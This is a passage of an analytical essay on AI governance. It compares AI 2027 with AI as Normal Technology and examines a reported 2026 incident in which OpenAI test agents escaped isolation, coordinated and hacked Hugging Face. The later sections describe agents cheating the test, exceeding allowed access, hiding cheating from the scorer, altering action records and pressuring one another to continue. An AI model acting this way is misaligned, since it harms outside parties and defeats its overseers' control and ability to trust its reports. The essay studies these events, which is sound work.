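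American policy in 2023 also addressed more immediate harms. President Joe Biden's executive order of October covered fraud, discrimination, privacy and lost jobs as well as the safety of the largest models. Between June and November, members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, election interference and workers' rights. In Britain, a House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee was evidently aware of the risk of distraction, but awareness may not be enough to prevent it.

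Funding for work on present harms also continued. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, after both open letters. On 1 November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's effects on society. The critics' causes might still have received even more if nobody had mentioned extinction. Interest in AI was rising so fast after ChatGPT that every cause connected with it could gain at once, which would hide a diversion of funds from one to another.

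Several comparisons would test the distraction claim better. Researchers could count the hours that parliamentary committees spent on each kind of risk before and after May 2023. They could ask foundations which applications they had turned down to make room for work on existential risk. They could also check whether a newspaper published fewer stories about bias or labour in weeks when it ran a story about extinction for reasons unrelated to present harms.

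*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither the debate between utopian and apocalyptic predictions nor the usual list of immediate harms describes the position of poorer countries well. In Kenya, for instance, misinformation was doing political damage before large language models arrived. The article also quotes an earlier argument that framing AI as an existential risk attracts investment into the digital economy while people in former colonies bear the burden.

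### Who can steer

The argument about attention rests on a disagreement about who can change the course of AI. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three texts on this question: a 2025 problem statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against superintelligence; Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023); and DAIR's 2022 research philosophy.

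MIRI argues that competition between labs is leading to machines that will disempower or kill everyone, and that nobody will be able to control what happens once such machines exist. Until then, it says, governments can control the outcome if they act together to build an "off switch" for AI development. Andreessen gives the leading role to entrepreneurs and markets, which he expects to solve every material problem if regulators don't interfere. DAIR wants communities affected by technology to help design it, to be paid for that work, and to have the right to refuse a system altogether. Of the three, only DAIR treats not building something as a normal outcome.

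Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three are deterministic, because each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its preferred remedy. They recommend a pragmatic alternative in which governments keep monitoring what AI systems do in practice and adjust their rules accordingly.

"Deterministic" is a strange word for these warnings, because they are conditional and all three texts call for action. A doctor who tells a patient that an infection will be fatal without antibiotics is not a fatalist. The comparison is more useful for showing how few people have a role in each text. MIRI gives little role to the communities that DAIR wants to empower, and Andreessen gives none to the governments that MIRI relies on. A reader who accepted any one of the texts would probably overlook policies that depend on the other actors.

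The comparison covers only one text per camp, and the texts are of different kinds. MIRI's is a forecast, Andreessen's is one investor's manifesto, and DAIR's mainly explains how the institute intends to do research. Different texts could have changed the result. For example, the "Stochastic Parrots" authors' 2023 reply relies heavily on government regulation of companies, which is less prominent in DAIR's research philosophy. On the existential-risk side, the pause letter first called for the labs to stop, and for governments to step in only if the labs did not.

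Oldenburg and Papyshev find traces of all these outlooks in official policy, including a British institute that studies both loss of control and bias. They say they do not know whether the ideas got there through lobbying, the media or some other route, and suggest interviewing the people involved.

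## AI 2027 and AI as normal technology

In April 2025, two groups of American researchers published long, incompatible accounts of AI's future. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story in which machines far surpass people at every intellectual task by the end of 2027. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, predicts that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. Kokotajlo and his colleagues later called for governments to slow AI development, but Narayanan and Kapoor think such drastic measures could do more harm than the technology.

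### From automated coding to superintelligence

*AI 2027*, whose lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had been a researcher at OpenAI, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. OpenBrain trains its AI mainly to speed up the company's own research. A speed-up multiplier of 1.5 means that the company improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

| Date in the story | What OpenBrain's AI can do | Multiplier |
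|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Solve well-specified coding problems very quickly | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Design and run experiments almost as well as the best human experts | 3 |
| March 2027 | Do any coding task the company's best engineer can, faster and more cheaply | 4 |
| June 2027 | Do most of the research, with little useful human help | 10 |
| August 2027 | Do all the intellectual work of AI research | 25 |
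| September 2027 | Do AI research better than any human | 50 |
| December 2027 | Do every intellectual task much better than the best human | Not given |

The multipliers are small compared with the amount of machine labour, because OpenBrain still needs computing power for its experiments. In March 2027 it has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times normal speed, yet its algorithms improve only four times as fast. Better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress, and the other half comes from additional computing power, which keeps growing at its normal rate. A multiplier of 10 therefore speeds up overall progress about fivefold. The scenario thus includes a bottleneck that is missing from Good's argument, and an intelligence explosion still happens.

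Kokotajlo and colleagues dated each step after March 2027 by estimating how long human researchers would need for it, then adjusting for help from AI. If AI made the work 25 times faster, for instance, four years of work on algorithms would take about two months. They thought the changes described for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking between ten weeks and five years.

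People make the important decisions for most of the story. Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models, and the American government strengthens its ties with the company because it fears losing its lead. By September 2027, the AI has goals that nobody intended, because its training rewarded it for appearing honest as well as for being honest. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that it "likes succeeding at tasks", and acknowledge the risk of anthropomorphising it. The plot requires only that the AI plan consistently towards the wrong goals, not that it have a mind in Searle's sense.

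OpenBrain's staff notice warning signs, someone leaks them to the press, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to keep racing. If they race, the AI ends up running the economy and kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. If they slow down, the company switches to a safer design and people survive. Lifland said in an AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the team had also tried to write a happy ending in which people had more than two or three months to solve the problem, but could not make the international politics believable.

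### Where the dates came from

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, then scrapped it and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. They also published numerical forecasts, but Lifland told AXRP that the team used those for automated coding and the speed of later progress mainly to explain its reasoning. They made few changes to the story as these forecasts developed, because moving it to 2028 would have meant a lot of rewriting.

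AI 2027 is named after the year its forecasters considered most likely for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. A forecaster can consider 2027 the most likely single year and still think AGI will probably arrive after it.

Critics of AI 2027 mostly attacked the curve it used to predict when coding would be automated. METR had found that the length of software tasks AI could complete doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and every four months after that. In March 2025, the best model had an 80% success rate on tasks that take people about 15 minutes. Doubling every four months would raise that to 16 hours by March 2027, but the scenario requires AI that can do tasks that take people years. Kokotajlo and colleagues reached that length by assuming that each doubling would take less time than the last.

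If the first doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 4/(1 − 0.9), or 40 months, at which point the curve becomes infinite. This runaway follows from the assumption that doublings speed up, just as it follows from an exponent above 1 in the growth law. METR's figure of 3.1 hours for May 2026 implies a doubling about every four months since March 2025. That fits the steady trend but doesn't rule out the accelerating one, because the two curves differ little at first.

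In July 2025 the team publicly pushed back its median for automated coding by a year and a half, and in December it replaced a graph that it had drawn incorrectly. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records that Kokotajlo's own median moved from 2028 at publication to the end of 2029 in August 2025, and to December 2030 by January 2026. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* treated this as a delay to human extinction, although the new forecast gave no date for extinction.

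The forecasts then moved the other way. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* brought forward Kokotajlo's date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. By this he means AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for programming. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Revising a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, but anyone who had drafted a law around one of these dates would have seen the date change before the law could pass.

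Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, but not that it changed any of his decisions. He could have read it as a warning against racing China, which the story presents as deadly, or against falling behind, since it also shows what an American government would fear if that happened. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, warn that believing in transformative AI creates pressure to get there first. If they are right, a story meant to alarm people about a race could encourage one.

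### The case for a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal technology" to mean that people and institutions determine what a technology does to society, and that this takes time. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI is unimportant. They distinguish invention, which produces new methods such as large language models; innovation, which turns methods into products; and adoption, in which people and organisations decide to use the products. Each has its own limits on how fast it can happen.

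Adoption is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the argument that AI is a normal technology, mentions its example of Epic's model for predicting sepsis, which performed poorly. A hospital has to test such a tool on its own patients, and a more intelligent model doesn't shorten the wait for enough of them to fall ill. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan writes that AI will transform society "over decades."

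*AI as Normal Technology* also denies that control simply passes to whoever or whatever is most intelligent. It calls the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent and expects a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. An online summary of the paper lists methods such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and "least privilege", which means giving a program only the access it needs. Restricting access limits the damage that even a very capable program can do.

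In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has most of these safeguards. It monitors its models, tests them with traps and keeps them inside the company, but it continues despite the warning signs because China is only a few months behind. So much of the disagreement is about whether companies in a race will keep the controls that slow them down. *AI 2027* offers a story about this but no data. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the history of safety rules in other industries, which includes few races as fast as this one.

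Because of their view of control, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in a few hands. They want governments to invest instead in resilience, society's ability to withstand misuse and accidents. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they argue that nonproliferation is brittle because it "relies on a single chokepoint". If one thief copies the restricted model, the protection is gone. Defences spread across society, such as faster repair of software flaws, still work when some fail.

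### Fast attackers and fast laboratories

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that benchmarks can mislead and that organisations are slow to change. It objects that Narayanan and Kapoor understate AI's impact after promising not to, and that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did. This last claim is too vague to settle, but two narrower objections are harder to answer.

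One objection to "AI as Normal Technology" is that slow adoption protects jobs better than it protects safety. A hospital needs approval and training before it uses a new model, but a criminal doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that many readers accept their economics but reject their views on safety. They reply that their case on misuse rests on resilience, not slow diffusion. They also write that policymakers who don't invest heavily in resilience will be forced into extraordinary measures that are more onerous and less effective. Their relaxed view of catastrophic risk therefore depends on heavy government investment in resilience, which may not happen.

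The other objection is that AI companies face few barriers to using their own models. Their engineers can try a new model the day it finishes training, without having to persuade a regulator or customer. Most of the intelligence explosion in *AI 2027* happens inside one such company, so slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would not prevent it.

In a note about a chart from Anthropic on how much of its research AI has automated, Narayanan distinguishes five steps that people tend to conflate: delegating tasks to AI, automating those tasks, automating a whole process, making faster progress, and starting an intelligence explosion. He expects AI to take over any task that people can specify, while people keep the work between those tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. He cites programming as a precedent. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need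 engineers, and it remains unclear how much the users of their software have benefited.

Before either text appeared, Fisher and Severini argued that such disputes are about the history of technology, not technical facts. This is true of disputes over how fast an economy absorbs an invention. But outsiders can measure whether AI speeds up research inside a laboratory if the laboratory gives them access, as one did in 2026.

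### The evidence by December 2026

Between August and October 2026, a small team from METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that growth in computing power didn't explain the speedup. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

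The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when other companies' models were included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors, so readers cannot check much of the reasoning.

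Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making overall AI progress 1.7 times as fast, a speed-up they placed five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The multipliers in the story suggest a smaller lead. If algorithms account for half of progress, a 1.7-fold overall speed-up requires algorithmic progress to be about 2.4 times as fast, and the story passes that figure around January 2027. Either way, *AI 2027* was close on the number most important to its plot, and the actual speed-up came slightly earlier than in the story.

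In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that the effect on researchers must be much larger than twofold. She estimates that algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. In a simple model where labour and computing power matter equally to research, and computing power is fixed, labour must rise by the square of that speed-up, to four to nine times its original level. Staff at Anthropic informally reported that AI made them about 12 times as productive, which roughly fits her estimate, but METR (2026) had warned in May that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

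*AI 2027* treats research judgement as one of the last skills to be automated. In the story, the AI of January 2027 chooses experiments as well as a scientist in the bottom quarter of OpenBrain's staff. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which tests this skill, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks whose results can be checked. Brendan Halstead, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, took this as a sign that automated coding was closer too. Much of research is harder to check, but the story does not seem to have overestimated AI progress on checkable tasks.

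AI 2027 overestimated the length of real tasks that AI can complete. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the scenario's task-length curve with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's task length is 111 times OpenAI's figure and 114 times Google's. The comparison is fair because the scenario uses the curve to support a claim about real work, even though the curve was extrapolated from benchmark tasks, which are tidier. Naam's finding is compatible with METR's if AI speeds up research by doing many short tasks while people connect them, which is close to what Narayanan predicts.

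In the story, China also brings its AI companies' research under state control in mid-2026 and concentrates computing power at one site. By August, the authors thought this had not happened.

Outside the laboratories, the software industry so far fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account better. Narayanan reports that customers have not dropped their software suppliers and had AI write replacements, as many people had expected, and that teams release software only moderately faster than before. This evidence covers one industry and comes from a party to the dispute. But demand for AI has grown much faster than a timeline of "decades" might suggest. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts revenue growth at leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualized eightfold in 2026. This growth shows that customers are adopting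 AI, but not yet that they are producing more with it.

The main question between the two texts is still open. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions readers drew from METR's findings. He thinks the findings clearly show that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had expected. He is less sure that progress will then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow it. In terms of the growth law, METR found feedback but could not determine its exponent. The hardest tests of *AI 2027* will come within a year, when its predicted dates for automated coding and superintelligence arrive. A forecast of gradual change over decades can't be tested nearly so soon, which makes it safer to make but less useful to a government that has to decide now.

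### When to regulate

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma in regulating new technology. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but people know too little about its effects to know what to change. By the time the effects are obvious, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the worst problem was dust from untarred roads. Collingridge recommended choices that people could correct cheaply if they proved wrong. He did not expect better forecasting to solve the dilemma.

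If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the dilemma is fairly mild for AI, because slow adoption gives governments years to observe and adjust. In *AI 2027*, it is about as severe as it could be, because officials have only months to learn, and they fail to correct an AI that resists correction.

The precautionary case is that governments should act before they have proof if the possible harm is permanent. This argument requires a substantial chance of disaster but not a firm date. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed that the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown that would delay superintelligence until 2040. That summer, Kokotajlo gave only even odds that AI would be able to take over AI research before 2029. In November, when the team moved its forecast to 2027, it called for an urgent pause or a substantial slowing of the most advanced development. The earlier date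 made the request more urgent, but the team already wanted a slowdown. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that if AI is a normal technology, drastic restrictions would make things much worse, for example by concentrating power in the few organisations with permission to build it.

The case for waiting to regulate, which Rishi Sunak made in 2023, depends much more on timing. Waiting works only if there is time to gather evidence and pass a law before the danger arrives. The European Commission proposed the AI Act five years before its powers over general-purpose models were due to begin. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives nine months after automated coding. A government that waited for automated coding before drafting a law would be far too late in that scenario, but would have plenty of time if change takes decades.

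Legislators can avoid choosing a date by passing a rule in advance that applies only once a model or company reaches a measured threshold. The AI Act's threshold for training computation is a simple example. Anthropic's safety policy has a more ambitious threshold, which is met when progress is twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

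METR's investigation shows how hard such a threshold is to apply. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra read METR's report as evidence that the company already had. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 includes values above and below two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed an early-warning threshold. If a law relied on such a measurement, regulators would need a right to see the data, since METR had access only because Anthropic granted it.

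Narayanan would instead target the fully closed loop, in which AI improves itself without people involved at enough points to oversee it. He thinks this loop matters more than superintelligence or the amount of computation, and is easier to regulate. An inspector could check who approves each stage of a company's research without deciding how intelligent its models are. Kokotajlo's team fears the same loop, so people who disagree by decades about when it might arrive could still support the same rule.

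| Approach | Does it depend on a date? | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Precautionary slowdown | Its urgency does, but the basic case needs only a substantial chance of permanent harm | Society loses benefits and power becomes concentrated, for a danger that was remote |
| Waiting for evidence | Yes, heavily | The law arrives after the harm |
| Capability triggers | No, if the law is already in place | The measurement is wrong, late or secret |
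| Resilience | Not for the decision to start, but defences take time to build | The danger arrives before the defences are ready |

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance that an AI able to take over AI research will arrive in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and wants plans that would work whether or not it does. Giving inspectors access to the laboratories' own measurements would work in either case. The inspectors could detect an intelligence explosion in time for a government to intervene, and if none came, their figures would be the best argument against an unnecessary pause.

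## The July 2026 Hugging Face break-in and the question of who acted

In July 2026, several hundred AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. Johnson and Verdicchio complained in 2017 that talk of autonomous machines hides the people behind them. That complaint is hard to apply to the break-in, because OpenAI's decisions and the agents' behaviour both clearly mattered.

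### From a test to a break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which each agent must break into a particular piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it used weaker safeguards than in its public products to find out what the models could do. An unreleased research model drove most of the activity.

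Some of the tasks may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

OpenAI intended most agents to work alone and many of them to have no internet access. Agents found ways around both restrictions during training in May and June. One team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know about the agents' messages or understand what they meant. Engineers fixed the flaws they knew about, which incidentally erased the messages, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board.

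Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

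Some agents became coordinators. One of them gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts on to others. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the rest. But the coordination was imperfect, and OpenAI quotes a complaint on the board about agents that blocked others' work and ignored requests to pause.

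Within hours of setting up the board, agents had found a way to work out the hidden strings without doing the tasks. But they had read a research paper about the test, which led them to believe that an automated scorer would also check how they had got each answer. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed with what they already had.

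Hugging Face's investigation indicated a simpler motive, that the intruders wanted the answers to the test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI also lists looking up solutions as a primary cause. METR's explanation is more convincing because it accounts for why agents that already had an answer kept going for days.

METR's researchers had over a thousand very long transcripts to read and gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also agreed with OpenAI not to assess the company's safeguards or how training had produced the behaviour. Their report is almost entirely about what the agents under investigation did, partly because of what OpenAI agreed to let outsiders study. METR also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of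 its drafting and editing decisions.

### Rogue agents, a bad test, or goals under pressure

Early news reports described the break-in as the AI's own act. Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* says the agent "ran amok" and "freed itself from confinement". Cybernetic Forests' *The System From Nowhere* collects headlines saying that the models "went rogue" (*The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*) and "escaped containment" (*Wired*). Some headline writers attributed the claim to OpenAI. But Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026) quotes a much plainer statement from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "We had a significant security incident during evaluation of our models".

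The language became more colourful after the August investigations. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) said the agents "built an organization" and "sacrificed their own".

Other accounts describe a dangerous test that OpenAI ran badly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings, including an alert from a monitoring tool on 27 June. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames a "flawed and exploitable testing environment". Cybernetic Forests objects that people who say the models went rogue leave out OpenAI's decisions to remove the models' cybersecurity blocks and to test them on a machine with a live network connection. The point about the network is slightly unfair, since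 OpenAI had tried to cut the agents off from the internet but left them an indirect route by mistake.

A third group of writers described agents that pursued a goal under conditions people had set. KQED, a Californian broadcaster, wrote, "The models were told to hack. They were not told to leave the building". OpenAI's own analysis is mostly of this kind. The company found that one training run had rewarded increasingly complex cheating, that agents rarely gave up on tasks that looked impossible, and that they adopted goals from one another.

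| Description | Who is responsible | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue agents escaped | The agents, or nobody | Stronger confinement, or a halt to building such agents |
| A company ran a badly contained test | OpenAI | Better isolation and monitoring, public disclosure, penalties |
| Agents pursued goals under conditions people had set | OpenAI, for the training and the tasks as well as the containment | All of the above except a halt, plus changes to what training rewards, a way for agents to give up, and investigation of their motives |

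People who blame only the containment and people who also blame the training would both hold OpenAI responsible, but they would give its engineers different advice. In early July the engineers treated the problem as a set of flaws, repaired them and carried on. If flaws had been the whole problem, the repair should have worked, but the agents found another way through within days. An engineer who thought the agents were stuck on impossible tasks and had learned that pooling their work helped would have expected them to look for one.

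The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents. For the most serious ones, METR wants investigators to find out what "motives" drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them. The Decoder's quotation marks around "motives" are a fair compromise, because investigators need a word for whatever made the agents persist but don't need to claim that the agents felt anything.

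### The case for calling AI a tool

Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, considers phrases such as "rogue agency" and "clandestine coordination" the latest in a long series of misleading metaphors. John McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" in 1955 largely to set his project apart from cybernetics, a rival field, and people have measured computers against human minds since then. The word "hallucination" similarly suggests that a language model normally perceives the truth and is having a temporary lapse. In Sinha's view, the model predicts a statistically plausible sequence of words in the same way whether its output is true or false. Sinha argues that such metaphors misdirect public concern and derail legal and policy frameworks.

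Fortune (2026) quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth as saying that phrases like "going rogue" make the challenge of control "much harder than it already is". Fortune adds that the language is convenient for AI companies, because human responsibility "dissipates" if the public believes agents act autonomously.

The most systematic version of this case predates the break-in. Margaryan's *AI is not an agent* (2025), an article for the Oxford Internet Institute, responds to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had called AI an agent and not a tool because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Margaryan writes that an agent acts "with forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness and self-reflexivity", which roughly means that it plans ahead, acts on purpose, corrects its own conduct and reflects on it. She thinks machines currently do none of this. She argues that treating the machine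 as a rival takes agency away from the individual and gives it to whoever designs and controls the machine. She also rejects the idea of AI as a collaborator, because it puts people and machines on the same level, and collaborators have to be capable of comparable moral responsibility.

The agents of July 2026 are hard to fit into this scheme. They worked on plans that took days. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", but gave its goal as a reason to continue. Margaryan could answer that this text only resembles forethought and reflection, and that no mind produced it. She may be right, but then her definition depends on whether the machine has a mind, which is Searle's question, and answering it would not have helped Hugging Face defend its servers.

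Her other claim, that people ought to keep AI under human control and use it for human purposes, is about what should happen, so an incident in which control failed is no argument against it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor combine the two claims in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, calling AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". It is still as reasonable to say that we should remain in control, but companies now seem to have to demonstrate that we can, since OpenAI did not have control of these agents for at least several days.

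In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) take what they call a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities on the break-in. They note that people in AI safety have largely treated such incidents as a crisis for alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals their makers intend. Yet they summarize the break-in as hundreds of agents hacking Hugging Face "to find how they were being graded", attributing a purpose to the agents because the episode is hard to explain without one.

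### Predicting a machine from its goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had an explanation for why such descriptions are hard to avoid. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. People taking the physical stance reason from the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. Those taking the design stance assume that it will work as its makers designed it to, which is how people rely on an alarm clock without knowing what is inside. Those taking the intentional stance treat it as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will do whatever would satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true.

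One of his favourite examples was a chess computer. Nobody could beat one by calculating the voltages in its circuits, and even its programmers could rarely predict a move by reading the code. But an opponent who assumes that it "wants" to win and "knows" the rules can usually predict that it will take an undefended queen.

The intentional stance helps explain behaviour in the break-in that the design of the test does not. Going by that design alone, an engineer who knew exactly how OpenAI's scorer worked, and that the agents had the answers by the first night, would have expected them to submit the answers and stop. To understand why they carried on, the engineer would also have to know that they "believed" something false about the scorer. Given that belief and the goal of passing, much of their behaviour makes sense, including their interest in the scorer, their attempts to alter records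 of their own actions, and their warnings to newcomers not to look at answers that might disqualify them.

Sinha's description of a model as a text predictor could be accurate for each word the agents produced without explaining any of this, just as describing a computer's voltages does not explain its chess move. The description is also incomplete, because OpenAI had trained these agents further by rewarding success at tasks. OpenAI's analysis suggests that this training strengthened the habits that led to the break-in.

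The intentional stance explains other behaviour less well. METR found that agents worried about the scorer reading their actions but not their written reasoning. A rational agent with their goal should have worried about both, since a scorer with the full transcript would have seen both, and METR is not sure why they didn't. The stance can also explain too much, because with hindsight one can invent a belief and a desire to fit almost any behaviour. A fair test would rerun the exercise in a sealed environment and truthfully tell half of the agents that nobody will check their methods. If METR is right about the motive, those agents should submit their answers early and take little interest in the scorer.

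A security team can use the intentional stance without assuming that the agents were conscious. Dennett thought that a system whose behaviour people can reliably predict in this way really has beliefs, and Searle disagreed with him for decades, but the team does not have to take a side. The stance also does not imply that the agents are to blame. If a dog digs under a fence to reach a neighbour's chickens, people explain the hole by what the dog wanted, but they hold the owner responsible for the damage.

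### Where Johnson and Verdicchio's charges hold

The "rogue" headlines are a very good example of what critics call sociotechnical blindness, which means overlooking the people and institutions behind a machine. Someone who read only the headlines would not learn that OpenAI had lowered the safeguards, set tasks that none of its models had ever solved, or missed warnings for weeks.

The charge that people hear "autonomy" as free will is partly right. "Going rogue" suggests that the agents had turned against their makers to serve their own interests, when they were trying to pass a test their makers had set. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the investigation, notes that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". Their efforts to hide cheating were aimed at the automated scorer. "Sacrificed their own" is also misleading. Coordinators looked for agents that had little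 budget left or thought they were already disqualified, and pressed them to run risky experiments. That is a sensible use of spare resources and can be explained without comradeship, although METR did find that the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers".

Johnson and Verdicchio's argument about control fits the break-in less well. They had said that robots do only what their software and hardware allow. That was true of the agents too, but OpenAI found out only afterwards what the agents' software and hardware allowed.

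They had also replied to Andreas Matthias that the designers of his galloping robot dog should have given it the goal of avoiding obstacles. Some of the agents had something like that goal. OpenAI quotes one reasoning that it "should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", since its task did not cover outside companies. It paused, and another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI presents this as an example of how agents can manipulate one another into behaviour nobody intended. Even a designer who supplies the right goal has to consider whether other goals will override it.

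Johnson and Verdicchio are still right about responsibility. OpenAI chose the model, the safeguards and the test, and it remains responsible even though it failed to foresee the details. But an account that mentioned only managers, budgets and faulty software would omit how goals spread from agent to agent, which is one of the things OpenAI most needs to fix. The sentence "OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI had failed to contain" covers both what the agents did and the company's failure.

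### Does humanlike language shift the blame?

Sinha, Seth and Fortune all assume that the wording affects what people think. Researchers can test this assumption, but the evidence so far is thin, and some of it comes from a very different subject. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Ziv Epstein and colleagues asked people about art that someone had made with an AI program, which they described to some people as a tool and to others as an agent. Calling the program an agent reduced the share of responsibility that people assigned to the artist who used it, as the critics would predict, but increased the share they assigned to the technologist who developed it.

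This is hard to apply to OpenAI, which both developed the models and ran the test. When people call the models agents, they might blame OpenAI less as the user but more as the developer. People may also assign credit for a picture differently from blame for a crime. A better experiment would give each participant one of three reports of the break-in, with the same facts but different wording: that the models went rogue, that OpenAI lost control of a test, or that the models were pursuing a goal OpenAI had trained them to pursue. Researchers could then ask participants how much OpenAI owes Hugging Face and whether the government should act against OpenAI.

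Events since July give the critics little support. After a summer of "rogue" headlines, 15 American states demanded transparency and accountability from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that the state was suing because OpenAI had endangered the public "when its agents went rogue". The writer evidently saw no conflict between calling the agents rogue and holding the company to account. But state prosecutors are not typical readers, and the language might still have made the public more forgiving toward OpenAI.

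### California's case against OpenAI

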